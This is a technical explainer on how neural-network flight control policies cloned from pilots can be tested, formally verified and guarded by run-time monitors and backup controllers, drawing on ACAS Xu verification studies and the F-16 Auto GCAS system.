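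Computers are now fast enough to run the 2.3 million flights. *FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed-wing simulator that calculates about 19.5 million time steps per second on one graphics card, with 100 steps for each second of flight. If each flight lasted 20 seconds, the simulator could finish them all in about four minutes, not counting the time to run the policy. Adding six more variables with five values each would increase this to 43 days, and adding another six would increase it to about 1,800 years.

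### What does a run of passes prove?

Statistical testing avoids this growth because the number of tests does not depend on the number of variables. The engineer chooses each flight's conditions at random from those the policy will meet in service and counts the failures. If the policy fails on a fraction p of such flights, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, after n passes and no failures:

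p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen tests, this is close to 3/n.

| Passes without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 147 | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 2.3 million | 0.00013% |

Even if all 56 F-16 runs had been random tests and the policy had passed every one, it might still fail about one flight in 19.

Aviation requires far lower failure rates. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control as one failure per billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying. At the speed El Hariry and colleagues report, a single graphics card could simulate those hours in about 21 months, not counting the policy's own computation, but this would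 bound the failure rate only in the simulator.

The formula does not work for a regular grid. Suppose a policy fails at every speed between 660 and 690 ft/s, which is a tenth of the range from 600 to 900. A grid with steps of 50 ft/s has points at 650 and 700, so the policy passes every test, and repeating the same grid would never reveal the failure. If 56 airspeeds were chosen at random from that range instead, the chance of missing the bad band would be about 0.3 per cent.

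Random tests must also match the conditions of use. If the engineer tests all airspeeds equally often, but the aircraft spends most of its time near 620 ft/s, the measured failure rate may be far from the rate in service. The tests must use new flights, too. An engineer who retrains a clone until it passes a fixed set of flights cannot then use those flights to estimate its failure rate.

Levy and Perl want a regulator to set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs, and the developer to show statistically that the system meets that rate over that range. They recommend RoMA, which can estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures. It makes many small random changes to one input and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate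 how often the confidence would exceed a set threshold.

On small networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 per cent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

For rates near one in a billion, the estimate would depend on the shape of the bell curve six standard deviations out. A thousand samples would rarely include anything beyond about three standard deviations, so they could not show whether the curve was accurate at six. RoMA also tests a classifier, one input at a time. An engineer could instead fit a curve to a measure of whole flights, such as the lowest altitude reached. But if a few flights ended in a stall, the results would form two groups, and a single bell curve would fit them badly.

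### Choosing tests more cleverly

*Latin hypercube sampling* spreads a fixed number of tests more evenly across each variable's range. For 56 flights, it divides the airspeed and altitude ranges into 56 slices each, then pairs the slices at random so that each appears exactly once. The flights then cover 56 airspeeds about 5 ft/s apart, instead of the grid's seven airspeeds 50 ft/s apart. This improves on a grid without adding flights when one variable causes most of the failures. It is less helpful when failures need a rare combination, such as low speed, high weight and a gust. The tests are also not independent, so the zero-failure formula does not strictly apply.

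*Importance sampling* tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose severe gusts affect one flight in 1,000, but the engineer includes them in half of 1,000 tests. If ten of those 500 gusty flights fail, and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 2 per cent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 50,000. Ordinary random testing would take about 50,000 flights to produce one such failure. The method works only if the engineer knows roughly which conditions are dangerous and how often they occur. With a cloned policy, the dangerous condition might be an ordinary airspeed that is missing from its demonstrations.

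Other methods use the results so far to choose the next test. In *falsification*, the engineer writes a rule, such as "never descend below 1,000 feet", and scores each flight by the margin by which it keeps the rule. An optimiser then changes the starting conditions and disturbances to lower the score. *Adaptive stress testing* trains a second program to disturb the aircraft step by step, and rewards that program for causing a failure with reasonably likely disturbances. It might show that a moderate gust is harmless in level flight but fatal halfway through a Split-S.

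The clearance searches are an early form of falsification. Ten flight control specialists from industry assessed the five methods in the GARTEUR project. Selier and colleagues report that optimisation was the most promising because it works with any criterion an engineer can calculate. It should therefore work with a neural network, which the optimiser can treat as a black box. In Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite's *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, the search also varied the pilot's stick movements, so it was not limited to manoeuvres that a test engineer had thought of.

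A search can do worse than a grid if the optimiser does not suit the problem. Varga's usual optimiser followed the slope of the results. On one measure of handling, small numerical errors made the slope unreliable, and the optimiser produced poorer results than the grid. Using a genetic algorithm to choose its starting points helped but required more computation. Simulated flights with a clone could cause similar trouble, because the outcome may barely change until the aircraft suddenly loses control.

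A search that finds a failure shows that the policy is unsafe at that point, at least in the simulator. If it finds none, the policy may be safe or the search may have missed a failure. Joos (2009), in *Flight control law clearance using optimization-based worst-case search*, considers it harder to rule out any weakness than to find one, because ruling it out requires finding the worst case over all conditions. This is why Airbus also wanted methods that clear a continuous region, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on COFCLUO, a European clearance project. However, these methods can fail to clear a region that is actually safe.

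### Learned controllers under changed conditions

Two studies from 2026 tested learned controllers on fixed-wing aircraft in conditions that an ordinary grid would leave out. Both used reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about cloned policies.

Marquis and Farhood trained their drone controllers with a rudder or aileron stuck at centre, or at a quarter or half of its full deflection to either side. They then tested the controllers with the surface stuck at positions in between. The standard network, which received the failed surface's position as an ordinary input, interpolated well. In about 1,000 simulated flights with various failures, its largest distance from the planned path after a rudder failure was 36.8 metres.

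In a further test, the failed surface jumped between positions for up to ten seconds. When that surface was the rudder, the standard network's largest error rose to 159.9 metres, and its average peak error rose from 11.6 to 79.4 metres. Some of the positions were beyond the trained range, but the constant changes were also new. The best versions with a hypernetwork stayed within 30 metres.

Testing a policy at a grid of trim conditions can miss failures that occur in the transitions between them. A policy might fly well at 600 ft/s and at 900 ft/s but still fail when a steep dive takes the aircraft from one speed to the other in a few seconds, particularly if the policy relies on a history of recent states.

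El Hariry and colleagues compared controllers on two simulated aircraft: the Airship V7, designed to fly close to the ground, and the Volantex Ranger, a small electric model. Controllers trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reached and held the commanded altitude in every test on both aircraft. These tests simulated still air and perfect sensors.

The team then disturbed a different PPO controller, which followed commands for bank angle, climb rate and airspeed through four manoeuvres. The table shows its typical bank-angle error.

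| Condition | Airship V7 | Volantex Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 2.0° | 1.3° |
| Strongest sensor noise | 2.0° | 1.4° |
| Sensor readings 80 milliseconds late | 20.6° | 9.7° |
| Commands 100 milliseconds late | 21.7° | 11.7° |

In the strongest turbulence, the Ranger left its safe flight envelope in all four manoeuvres, whereas the V7 completed them all. But the V7 failed one manoeuvre in medium turbulence. El Hariry and colleagues attribute this to chance, because they used only one random sequence of gusts for each test. A tester who had tried only the strongest setting would have concluded that the V7 could handle turbulence.

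Test results may not apply to a slightly different network either. Marquis and Farhood varied a setting that controls how much the hypernetwork can alter the main network. The controllers performed well with the moving rudder when the setting was 32 or 64, but peak errors exceeded 150 metres when it was 48. An engineer who retrains a clone or changes its size therefore needs to repeat the tests, even if the change looks minor.

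### Errors in the simulator

In simulation, all of these methods test the policy against a model of the aircraft. Engineers allow for errors in the model by varying its parameters. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the most damaging errors in the aerodynamic coefficients, within limits taken from flight data. Training against this adversary produced a more robust controller than training with random errors. A tester could use a similar adversary to look for weaknesses in a finished clone.

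Varying the coefficients does not add effects that the model leaves out. The main GARTEUR model, for instance, did not include the compression of air at high subsonic speeds, so testing other masses or centres of gravity would not have revealed a problem caused by it.

Ground effect, the change in lift and drag close to the ground, is another example. In El Hariry and colleagues' simulator, flying at a height of a quarter of the wingspan reduced the thrust that the V7 needed by 25 per cent. With ground effect switched off, the simulator agreed almost perfectly with JSBSim, an established flight simulator that they say does not model ground effect. With it switched on, the two gave noticeably different airspeeds at a height of one metre. A landing policy could pass the same tests in two simulators that both omit ground effect, but make a real aircraft float past its touchdown point.

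A search can also find failures that come from errors in the simulator rather than weaknesses in the policy. This is a particular risk when a neural network replaces the flight model to save time. Lundqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Error-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Optimal Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, warn that an optimiser will exploit such a network's errors, and they correct its predictions against the equations of motion at every step. Missing a real failure is more dangerous, and this happens whenever the simulator cannot reproduce the failure, as with *FalconWing*'s two failed landings.

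Flight tests, such as those of the X-62A, a modified F-16, can expose errors in the flight model at the conditions flown. At other conditions, the model extrapolates from wind-tunnel measurements and earlier flights. If nobody has flown the real aircraft at 900 ft/s and 10,000 feet, a simulated pass there depends on the accuracy of the flight model as well as on the policy.

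## What can formal verification prove between the test points?

A test flight checks only one starting airspeed and altitude. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that covers every condition in a continuous range, such as all airspeeds from 700 to 750 ft/s, so it rules out failures between test points. Like a simulated flight, the proof depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model.

An *output proof*, which researchers call open-loop verification, concerns only the network. It shows that the network's output has a certain property for every input in a set, such as never pulling the nose up when the angle of attack is above 25 degrees. A *closed-loop proof* shows that the aircraft and the network, acting on each other over time, never reach an unsafe state. This is much harder to prove because the proof must account for how the aircraft moves.

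### A proof for a two-neuron policy

Suppose a policy corrects an aircraft's pitch error e, in degrees, using a network with two *ReLU* neurons. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The policy's command is

u = −0.65·ReLU(e) + 0.65·ReLU(−e)

which always equals −0.65e. If the error is anywhere between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the command must be between −0.65 and 0.65. This *interval bound* is an output proof. It covers infinitely many pitch errors in one short calculation.

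A closed-loop proof also needs a model of the aircraft, such as

e(t+1) = e(t) + k·u(t)

Here k is the elevator's strength, set to 1 at 600 ft/s and 20,000 feet. As in the earlier example of overcorrection, each step multiplies the error by 0.35 in that condition and by about −1.03 at 900 ft/s and 10,000 feet, where k is about 3.1. The output proof holds in both conditions, but the policy is safe only in the first.

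To prove safety in the closed loop, an engineer calculates the *reachable set*, which contains every state the aircraft could be in after each step. The aircraft is safe if this set contains no unsafe states. With k = 1, the true reachable set after one step runs from −0.35 to 0.35.

Simple interval arithmetic gives a much wider range. It adds the largest error, 1, to the largest command, 0.65, and gets 1.65, even though the policy never gives that command when the error is 1. After ten steps, the calculated range is about ±150 degrees, while the true error is less than 0.0001 degrees, so the engineer would fail to prove that a good policy was safe.

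Splitting the starting range into eight pieces, each 0.25 degrees wide, shrinks the calculated range after one step to ±0.51 degrees. This lies inside the starting range, so the error must stay within ±1 degree however long the flight lasts. But splitting each of twelve state variables into eight pieces would produce about 69 billion combinations. Modern tools therefore also track how the command depends on the state, which in this example gives the exact answer without splitting.

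The proof can also cover a range of flight conditions. For any elevator strength k from 1 to 3, each step multiplies the error by a number between −0.95 and 0.35, so the error always shrinks. This proves the policy is stable across that range, including at values nobody has tested. An engineer would like a similar proof for a real policy over a whole grid of airspeeds and altitudes.

### Networks cloned from a table

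Much of the research on verifying aviation networks concerns ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that gives unmanned aircraft turning advice. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to reproduce this table rather than a pilot's actions.

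Each network receives the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that these tests could not rule out faulty advice at untested points in the continuous range of inputs. Their program, also called Reluplex, could analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

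Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons. If an engineer knows which of them output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which the standard simplex method can solve. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by letting some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairing them. It splits a neuron into its two cases, zero or positive output, only after several repairs have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

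Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved, for example, that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Another property held in 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's, confirming a problem already seen in simulations. Because the program used rounded arithmetic, they did not claim that the proofs were certain to be correct.

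These were all output proofs. They did not show that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, since that depends on how the aircraft moves and on the advice it receives in the following seconds.

### Proving that the aircraft never collide

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an aircraft using the networks would never collide. To make the task as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that the other aircraft flew straight, the sensors were perfect, both speeds stayed constant during an encounter, and the aircraft using the networks followed every advisory immediately. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

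They rounded the aircraft's state before giving it to the networks, so each network had only a finite number of possible inputs. Then they worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds, headings and previous advisory.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
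3. They ran the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision.
4. They repeated this until no states remained, which proved that group safe, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart. In that case, they had found a route from a normal starting position to a collision.

They replayed any such route with the original networks, without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they used finer rounding and tried again.

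| Speed of the aircraft using ACAS Xu (ft/s) | Speed of the other aircraft (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 185 | Rounded system proved safe |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Rounded system proved safe |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | Original system collided at 964 ft/s |
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Original system collided; found within a minute |

In one collision, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the system turned it back. The proof at 200 and 185 ft/s was correct for the rounded system, but it did not reveal collisions at other speeds. An engineer who proves that a cloned pilot policy is safe at one airspeed could likewise miss unsafe behavior at others.

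Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations of encounters in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation. Batches of 1.5 million averaged 0.07 collisions, so most contained none. In the simulated collisions, the aircraft using ACAS Xu never flew faster than 343 ft/s, so the simulations missed the danger at 964 ft/s.

The safety proofs have two gaps: they apply to the system with rounded inputs, not to the original networks, and they check for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 ft/s, could pass through the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks, because crossing it would take them less than half a second. Bak and Tran write that the method could be extended to continuous time.

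One collision may have been caused by a jump in the other aircraft's bearing from −180 to 180 degrees. The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at the same moment. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to a network. A cloned policy that receives heading as a single number could respond just as abruptly when the aircraft turns through the point where the number jumps.

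### How long does a proof last?

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) verifies two simplified systems, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents, by calculating reachable sets forwards from the start of an encounter.

Such proofs hold only if the pilot's actions stay within assumed limits. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) proves that a vertical collision avoidance system prevents collisions if the pilot's acceleration stays within set limits. If the pilot may accelerate at up to half the acceleration of gravity, the calculated set of reachable states overlaps the collision zone and the guarantee is lost. A collision may still be impossible, because the calculated set is larger than the true one.

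Forward calculations also usually stop after a fixed time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes the time limit by starting from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the safe actions in each state. Earlier researchers had proved that an aircraft obeying such a rule would avoid collisions indefinitely. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer converted the rule into a property of the network's output and checked that property for every state the rule covered. If the network always chooses a permitted action, the earlier proof applies to it too, with no time limit.

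They applied this method to VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLU neurons, assuming that the other aircraft flew level. The networks' advice was safe after two of the eight previous advisories examined, "do not climb" and "do not descend", but unsafe after the other six. In one case, the network issued an advisory to descend to a pilot who had been climbing, causing a near collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, the team found unsafe advice even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

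The forward proof of the vertical system and these failures may be compatible. The proof started 40 seconds before the aircraft met, with no advisory in force, while Teuber and colleagues included encounters that started much later with an advisory already active. Some of those situations might never arise if the system gave advice from the start. A proof for a cloned policy would also depend on whether the policy flies from the beginning or takes over partway through a manoeuvre.

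### Correcting a network with a stored table

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes safety nets that researchers at the German Aerospace Center built for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. In a *safety net*, a network supplies most of the advice, and a small stored table supplies the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. Together they reproduce the original table exactly. The researchers did this instead of trying to prove that every encounter was safe.

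The networks were trained on every entry in the original tables and then checked on every entry, so they did not have to generalise and overfitting was harmless. On average, the HorizontalCAS networks matched 99.65 per cent of the entries and the VerticalCAS networks matched 97.77 per cent. VerticalCAS has about 36 million entries, so the stored table had to correct roughly 800,000 of them. The complete safety nets used 4.8 and 223 mebibytes of memory, compared with at least 4,096 for a full table-based system.

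A network that matches every table entry may still give wrong advice between entries. Suppose the table recommends a strong left turn when the other aircraft is 1,000 or 1,200 feet away. A network could match both entries and still recommend a right turn at 1,100 feet. Christensen and colleagues prevent this by rounding the measured state to the nearest table entry before the network receives it, but the aircraft then gets advice meant for a slightly different situation.

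*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier safety net that covered the space between table entries. The team divided the inputs into boxes with table entries at their corners. A program called DeepPoly calculated bounds on the network's outputs throughout each box, and slower programs, including Reluplex, examined the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle. If the team could not prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout a box, the system used the stored table for that box.

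This proof covered 304,000 boxes, but it fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 ft/s. Varying both speeds would have required about 36.8 billion boxes. The team chose the fixed speeds because the advice is usually similar when an aircraft flies more slowly, but that does not extend the proof to other speeds. Christensen and colleagues also fixed both speeds in HorizontalCAS, at 200 ft/s.

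A safety net is also unsafe if its table is unsafe. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier work showed that the original proposal for the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, was unsafe.

### What changes when the expert is a pilot?

An engineer can check whether a clone agrees with the human pilot only along the recorded flights, because no table lists the right command for every state.

A clone of a conventional controller is easier to check because the engineer can calculate the controller's command for any state. A table with seven values for each of the nine motion variables would be only slightly larger than the VerticalCAS table, but its roll angles would be about 50 degrees apart, which is too coarse for a policy to fly properly. With 20 values for each variable, the table would have 512 billion entries.

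Engineers can instead try to prove limits on the flight itself, such as an angle of attack below 29 degrees or an altitude above 1,000 feet. They do not need to know what the pilot would have done, but they do need a closed-loop proof, which is harder for a cloned pilot than for ACAS Xu for several reasons.

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories, so Bak and Tran had only five possible commands to consider at each backward step. A pilot's commands are continuous, and rounding the throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder to 20 positions each would still give 160,000 combinations per step.

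A cloned policy may also use a much longer history. The only past information ACAS Xu uses is its previous advisory. Goktas Sever and colleagues' F-16 policy uses 50 samples, and if each contains all 18 recorded variables, the network has 900 inputs. Many combinations of those inputs could never occur in flight, but to exclude them the proof must account for how each sample follows from the earlier ones. The original version of Reluplex also could not analyse the policy's LSTM layers, because they do not consist of ReLU neurons.

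Finally, ACAS Xu researchers can use a very simple model of flight. Bak and Tran's modeled aircraft turned at a fixed rate without changing speed, which let them calculate its earlier positions exactly. A fighter's aerodynamics are far more complicated. *BEACON* (2024) describes an F-16 model with 16 nonlinear differential equations. The model was used to look for failures in a ground-collision avoidance controller, which is easier than proving that none exist.

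Aerodynamics also made verification difficult for a smaller aircraft, a drone modelled on the gliding seed of the *Alsomitra* vine. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) used special training to make the drone's neural controllers more robust, but the limits of the verification tools and the complexity of the drone's motion restricted what they could prove.

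### How far do flight-control proofs reach?

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests tools that calculate reachable sets for systems with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes three examples that resemble flight control. The airplane and attitude controllers were cloned from other controllers or demonstrations. The report does not describe how the quadrotor's controller was trained.

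| | Airplane | Attitude control of a rigid body | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Network | 12 inputs, 6 outputs | Three layers of 64 neurons | Three layers of 64 neurons |
| Flight time | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Starting conditions | Three velocities from 0 to 1; three angles from 0 to 57° | Each variable within a range of 0.01 | Position and velocity within ±0.4; no tilt or rotation |
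| Result | Three tools found a failure | Three tools proved it safe | Two tools proved that it reached and held its target height; one could not decide |

The cloned airplane controller strayed too far sideways within 0.7 seconds when it started with each velocity and angle at its highest value. Even a proof of safety would have shown little about other airspeeds or altitudes, because the controller sets the forces and moments on the aircraft directly. The model therefore leaves out how air density and airspeed change the effect of the controls.

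The quadrotor proof is more impressive because it covers twelve variables and 50 consecutive commands. The tool CORA completed it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the starting conditions into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could complete the proof only after shrinking the starting range from ±0.4 to ±0.004, although the controller appeared to work throughout the larger range in its simulations.

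Five seconds is short for an aerobatic manoeuvre. The half-loop of a Split-S takes about 16 seconds at a steady 0.2 radians per second. The calculated reachable set tends to grow at each step, so a proof that works for five seconds may fail at 16 even if the policy is safe. The competition's networks are also small, with no more than about 1,000 neurons each, while the F-16 policy has over a million parameters.

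A proof can also depend on how often the controller updates its command. Three tools proved that a cloned pendulum controller met its requirement when it updated every 0.05 seconds, but a fourth tool, which modeled the control as continuous, found a failure. An engineer therefore has to model the aircraft computer's actual timing, including any delay.

Training a policy to be verifiable can make a proof much easier. In a robot navigation task from the same competition, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) calculates approximate reachable sets throughout training and penalises the policy when those sets include unsafe states. An engineer could add such a penalty to the behaviour cloning loss, but the policy might then copy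 the pilot less closely where the pilot flew near a limit.

### Learned safety certificates

Another approach is to find a *barrier function*, which gives each state a number that is zero or positive if the state is acceptable and negative if it is unsafe. If the policy can never make this number go from zero or positive to negative, an aircraft that starts in an acceptable state stays safe indefinitely. Proving this does not require calculating each step of the flight.

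For the two-neuron policy, a possible barrier function is B(e) = 1 − e², which is negative when the pitch error exceeds 1 degree in either direction. At any elevator strength from 1 to 3, the error shrinks, so B cannot become negative. At a strength of 3.1, an error of 1 degree becomes about −1.03 degrees and B falls to about −0.06. B therefore proves safety at some flight conditions but not at others.

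A barrier function for a whole aircraft is hard to write down, so researchers train a second network to learn one. A verification program searches for states where the learned function fails the conditions for a barrier function, and the researchers add those states to the training data and retrain the network. The learned function is called a *safety certificate*, but it proves nothing until the program has checked it everywhere.

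That check requires much more computation as the number of variables grows. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) point out in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that a system visits only a tiny part of its possible states. If a check needs 100 points along each variable, twelve variables require 10²⁴ points, whereas a single path through those states might need only about 100.

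They therefore check the certificate during operation. At each moment, their program calculates a region containing every state the system could soon reach, then verifies the certificate throughout that region. The program doesn't need access to the policy, so in principle it could work with a cloned LSTM network. But the prediction of where the aircraft could go must be reliable, and each check must finish before the next is due.

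Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated satellite approaching another spacecraft. An aircraft in a Split-S would have much less time to respond to a warning, and the policy that caused the problem might not be able to correct it. Another controller would have to take over while the aircraft could still recover.

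## Can a monitor and a backup controller make an unproven policy safe to fly?

*Run-time assurance* checks a policy's commands during flight and overrides any that would endanger the aircraft. The safety proof has to cover the override system, which is usually much simpler than the policy. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the policy and can retrain it without repeating the proof.

The basic design repeats four steps many times a second:

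1. The untrusted policy reads the aircraft's state and proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates the state that this command would lead to.
3. A decision rule passes the command to the aircraft if a backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe from that new state.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over, often with a simple manoeuvre such as rolling level and pulling up.

The monitor uses only states and commands, so it works the same way whether the controller is a cloned policy, a policy trained by trial and error or a human pilot. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) caution in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor should add to an engineer's confidence in the controller, not replace that confidence.

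### When must the backup take over?

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The *safe set* is the part of it from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash. The backup must take over while the aircraft is still in the safe set. It is too late if the monitor triggers only after a rule is broken, such as when the aircraft drops below its minimum altitude.

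An engineer can calculate the safe set before flight and store it, but this becomes very difficult for a system with many variables. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre during flight, starting from the state the policy's command would produce. The simulation can last only a few seconds, so it must end in a condition that the backup can hold indefinitely. For a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop as a car can, that condition can be circling at a safe height.

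Simulating the backup also makes it possible to use an unverified backup controller. If that controller fails to find a new escape route, the aircraft follows the last one that passed the check. But the further ahead the prediction extends, the more sensitive it becomes to sensor noise and modelling errors.

### The last safe altitude in a dive

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and must stay above 1,000 feet. The backup takes one second to roll the wings level, then pulls up at a constant load of n g. If airspeed V stays constant, the height lost is

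V sin γ × 1 second + (V²/g) ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where γ is the dive angle and g is the acceleration of gravity. The first term is the descent during the roll, and the second is the descent during the pull-up.

| Airspeed (ft/s) | Load in the pull-up | Height lost in the roll (ft) | Height lost in the pull-up (ft) | Last safe altitude (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 424 | 2.5 g | 300 | 997 | 2,297 |
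| 600 | 5 g | 424 | 790 | 2,214 |
| 900 | 5 g | 636 | 1,778 | 3,414 |

The backup controller must take over 1,200 feet higher at 900 ft/s than at 600 ft/s. A monitor set up for 600 ft/s but used at 900 ft/s would let the aircraft sink 1,200 feet below its altitude floor, and the aircraft would crash if it were over flat ground at sea level.

The slowest aircraft also needs more height than the one at 600 ft/s. The table is based on a wing that can produce at most 5 g at 600 ft/s before it stalls. At 424 ft/s the dynamic pressure is half as great, so the wing can produce only 2.5 g. An engineer who checked the backup at 600 and 900 ft/s and assumed that slower flight needed less height would set the override too low.

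### Switching controllers or adjusting the command

In a *simplex* design, the decision rule selects either the policy's command or the backup's. This design is easy to understand and test, but the switch can be abrupt. If control returns to the policy as soon as the danger passes, the policy may steer back into it, and the system may then switch back and forth rapidly. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a clear path ahead or a human's approval.

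*Active set invariance filtering* changes the policy's command by the smallest amount that keeps the aircraft in the safe set. It uses a barrier function B, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the aircraft's state changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)u under command u, the filter picks the command closest to the policy's that satisfies

∇B(x) · [f(x) + G(x)u] ≥ −α(B(x))

The left side is the rate at which B changes. The function α is zero when B is zero and increases with B, so B may fall quickly when the aircraft is far from the edge but must stop falling at the edge. A command that meets this condition must also be available everywhere in the safe set. Otherwise the aircraft could reach a state where no permitted control movement is strong enough to meet it.

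For the 45-degree dive with the wings already level, B can be the aircraft's spare height: its altitude minus the lowest altitude from which a 5 g pull-up would clear the floor. With α(B) = kB, the inequality reduces to a minimum load that the aircraft must pull:

n ≥ 5 − kB(5 − cos γ) / (V sin γ)

Holding a steady 45-degree dive takes about 0.7 g. With k set to 0.5 per second, and assuming the aircraft responds immediately, the filter requires at least these loads:

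| Spare height (ft) | Minimum load at 600 ft/s | Minimum load at 900 ft/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No change to a steady dive | 1.6 g |
| 500 | 2.5 g | 3.3 g |
| 100 | 4.5 g | 4.7 g |
| 0 | 5 g | 5 g |

A simplex design would let the dive continue until almost no spare height remained, then pull 5 g. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. A larger k would make it intervene later and more abruptly.

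Hobbs and colleagues compared both designs on a simulated vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle. They tested two versions of each, one with a stored safe set and one with a simulated backup. All four versions allowed the vehicle to use a similar range of states, though the filters were slightly more cautious. In the simplex version with the simulated backup, the predicted escape path slightly crossed the safety limit, so a real system would need a buffer.

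### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a simplex design already in service, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the path, plus a safety buffer, touches the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft will clear the ground.

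In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Preventing collisions was the third priority in the system's design, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers counted an activation as unwanted unless less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. At the descent rate in the 2016 incident, an aircraft loses at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

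The designers were this strict because pilots can turn the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots do so. A cloned policy would not turn off its monitor in response to false activations, so the monitor could act earlier and keep a larger buffer, although it would then interrupt more manoeuvres that would have ended safely.

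Auto GCAS also stays inactive at very low airspeed, at an excessively high angle of attack, during landing and refuelling, and when a system it depends on has failed. These exclusions make sense with a trained pilot, who seldom stalls a fighter by accident. A cloned policy flying outside its demonstrated conditions could easily stall the aircraft, which might leave it in a state where this backup is unavailable.

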